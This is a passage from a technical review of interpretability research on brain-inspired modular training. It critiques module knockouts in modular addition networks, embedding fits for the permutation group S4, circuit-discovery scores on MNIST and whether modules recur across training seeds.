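Distortions of 0.4 would not harm the complete network but could cause many errors after any single knockout. Under this explanation, all three modules do the same job with different values of k.

Evidence from ordinary networks supports this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each hidden neuron settles on a single k and gives a noisy signal, and that the noise cancels when the signals of many neurons are added. The paper also calls this majority voting, but its votes come from single neurons, 512 of them in one hidden layer, and its networks were trained without a position-dependent weight penalty.

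Some of the damage might also come from the knockout itself. If a module's activations normally average 2 and the knockout sets them to zero, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Replacing the activations with their average would remove the module's information without this shift.

Liu and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove random groups of neurons as large as the module, which is the control that Hod and colleagues used. This control matters because almost any removal may be harmful in a very sparse network. In Liu and colleagues' network for separating two interleaved classes of points, which had six useful hidden neurons, deleting any single weight caused errors. The random groups would have to consist of active neurons in the same layers as the module, since most neurons in a BIMT network do almost nothing and removing them would make any module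 look important by comparison.

Even if the modules are real, removing one might do less damage than removing a random group of neurons, because a random group takes some neurons from each module and could spoil all three, while removing one module leaves the other two intact. The pattern of errors would be more informative than their number. In the example above, the most likely errors after removing the module with k = 21 are answers 7 away from the correct one, and removing the module with k = 8 should make errors of 3 most likely. Removing random groups should not produce such specific patterns.

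### Nine neurons for the permutations of four objects

Liu and colleagues also trained a BIMT network on the group S₄, the 24 ways to reorder four objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to output the result of applying one after the other. One possible solution assigns each reordering a 3 by 3 matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. Such an assignment is called a representation of the group, and it is faithful if no two reorderings share a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks learn group operations through such representations.

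Only nine embedding neurons remained active, which Liu and colleagues note is the number of entries in a 3 by 3 matrix. One of them, neuron 22, gives the sign of each reordering, which is 1 for even reorderings and −1 for odd ones. Each of the other eight is close to 1 or −1 for some reorderings and zero for the rest, in patterns that correspond to subgroups of S₄ or their cosets (shifted copies). The match with known mathematics is impressive because nobody built these patterns in.

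The match in the number of neurons is less so. Liu and colleagues tested whether the nine neurons are a linear transformation of the nine matrix entries, by minimizing

Σ |Eᵢ − V vec(A Mᵢ A⁻¹)|² / Σ |Eᵢ|²

Here Eᵢ is the learned embedding of reordering i, Mᵢ is its matrix, vec lists the matrix's entries, and A and V are free to vary. A perfect linear match would give 0. The lowest value was 0.56 for each of 100 random seeds. The researchers conclude that the embedding is not a linear transformation of the faithful representation.

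The agreement between seeds adds little evidence, because A makes no difference to the best fit. A acts linearly on the matrix entries, so V can absorb it, leaving an ordinary linear regression with a single lowest error. That error is only slightly below the 0.625 expected if the entries were fitted to 24 random numbers instead of the embedding, because nine independent predictors explain on average 9/24 of the squared size of such numbers.

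The sign neuron is part of the reason the fit fails. The sign is a separate representation of S₄, uncorrelated with every entry of the 3 by 3 matrices, so a network with a sign neuron has at most eight neurons left for the nine entries. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network combines several representations to make the embedding sparser. Their measure of effective size is about 80 for the learned embedding and between 108 and 153 for three versions of the matrices, and an L1-type penalty favors smaller effective sizes. S₄ has five basic representations with 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24 entries in total, and any set of 24 numbers, one for each element of S₄, is a linear combination of these entries. The failed fit therefore rules out a single 3 by 3 representation but not a linear mixture of several.

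### Searching for circuits automatically

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one of its behaviors. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT makes circuits easier to find. He trained one MNIST network with each of the five methods that Liu and colleagues compared, and looked for a circuit that detects closed circles and another that detects straight lines.

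The search uses activation patching. To find the circuit for circles, the program runs the network on an 8 and then on a 3, which looks similar but has no closed circle. It copies one neuron's activation from the first run into the second and checks how close the outputs come to those for the 8. It repeats this for every neuron and keeps the ones in each layer that bring the outputs closest as the circuit. The search for circles also uses the pair 6 and 5, and the search for straight lines uses pairs such as 4 and 9.

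Nainani scored each circuit by the difference between its outputs and those of the full network, where lower is better, and by its sparsity, the share of connections it leaves out:

| Training | Difference, circles | Sparsity, circles | Difference, lines | Sparsity, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% |
| L1 with distance weighting | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% |
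| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |

BIMT had the best score in every column, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves circuit discovery. For circles, BIMT has a clear lead, although its circuit and the L1 circuit distinguished 3 from 8 about equally well (97.0% and 96.1% accuracy, respectively). For lines, BIMT and L1 are nearly tied on the difference in outputs.

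The margins of error come from repeating the measurement on 50 samples of 500 images, and do not include variation between training runs. The L1 networks with and without swaps in the table give a rough idea of that variation, because they should differ only by chance. Swaps under plain L1 should only relabel the neurons, provided the optimizer's averages move with them, and activation patching ignores neuron order. The L1 results differ by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines, in opposite directions. BIMT's lead over L1 is well above this for circles, at 1.07, but is only 0.05 for lines.

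The difference in outputs also depends on the size of a network's outputs, so penalties that shrink those outputs could improve the score without improving the circuit. BIMT's searches were only 0.6% and 1.8% faster than those for L1, which is unsurprising because the program tests every neuron whether or not it is active.

Nainani's test provides little evidence about whether modules do separate work, because it doesn't score whether a circuit's neurons belong to one module. He also warns that squeezing a network into fewer neurons might leave each neuron responding to several unrelated things, which would make even a small circuit hard to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that circuit discovery in general often yields circuits that reproduce the network's behavior poorly, and that single neurons may be the wrong units to build circuits from.

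No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the test on BIMT networks. The nearest results concern other penalties. Golechha and colleagues found smaller circuits in networks with preset groups, but no longer claim that the groups specialize more. Better controls are now easier to run because *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for circuit analysis, combines thirteen discovery methods with matched baselines.

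### Do the same modules come back?

If modules reflect the structure of the task, retraining should produce them again. In the modular addition network, adding tiny noise to the starting weights left most modules in place, but Liu and colleagues report that new random seeds produced a variety of modules, and even the number of modules changed from run to run.

They also found similarities. All the networks looked like trees, and one pattern appeared many times, with three neurons of the first hidden layer connecting to one in the second. The number of modules was usually odd, which they count as support for majority voting. This evidence is weak because an odd number prevents ties when there are two options, but here there are 59 possible answers, and sums of scores rarely tie anyway. The result could also be due to chance. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, at least four of six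 runs would have an odd number about a third of the time.

The analysis by He and colleagues suggests why seeds matter so much. In their networks, different values of k compete within each neuron, and the one with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned phases wins. Tiny noise would seldom change which value wins, but a new seed changes the starting strengths and phases, so a different value may win. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the winners are spread evenly over the possible values. There are 29 possible values modulo 59, since k and 59 − k give the same scores. If each run of a BIMT network with three circular modules ended up with three different values at random, two runs would have none in common 71% of the time.

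The reviewer who expected larger networks to vary more between runs also doubted that swaps would scale, and noted that the MNIST network was already hard to interpret. Nainani found that swaps raised the memory needed for training almost 1.5 times and made training much slower, which supports part of the concern. Liu and colleagues suggested arranging modules in a hierarchy to help with scale. In the published article, they add that the structure shared between runs might be enough for interpretation.

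Liu and colleagues left it to future theory to establish which networks are equivalent, but researchers could already test part of the question. They could train several BIMT networks from different seeds and find the groups in each from its graph alone. They could then use activation matching to pair the active neurons of two runs, and check whether neurons that share a group in one run also share a group in the other. If each run has 30 active neurons in three groups of ten, two neurons from the same group would still share a group in the other run 9/29, or 31%, of the time under random pairing, so the observed agreement would have to be clearly higher. Researchers should repeat the procedure with L1 networks. Finally, knocking out matching groups should cause the same kinds of errors in both runs.

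In modular addition, however, this comparison could miss modules that do the same job. Embedding neurons with different values of k have uncorrelated activations across the 59 inputs, so they would not match well. But a run with k = 1, 8 and 21 is equivalent to one with 2, 16 and 17. Multiplying every input and answer by 2, modulo 59, turns the first set into 2, 16 and 42, and 42 gives the same scores as 17. No such renaming makes a run with k = 1, 2 and 3 equivalent to these two, because its correct answer leads by only 0.08 instead of 0.91.

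For this task, researchers can try all 58 multipliers before matching neurons, which lets them separate superficial differences from fundamental ones. Nobody has a comparable list of renamings for handwritten digits, so if groups from two runs don't match, the modules may differ or the comparison may have missed an equivalence.
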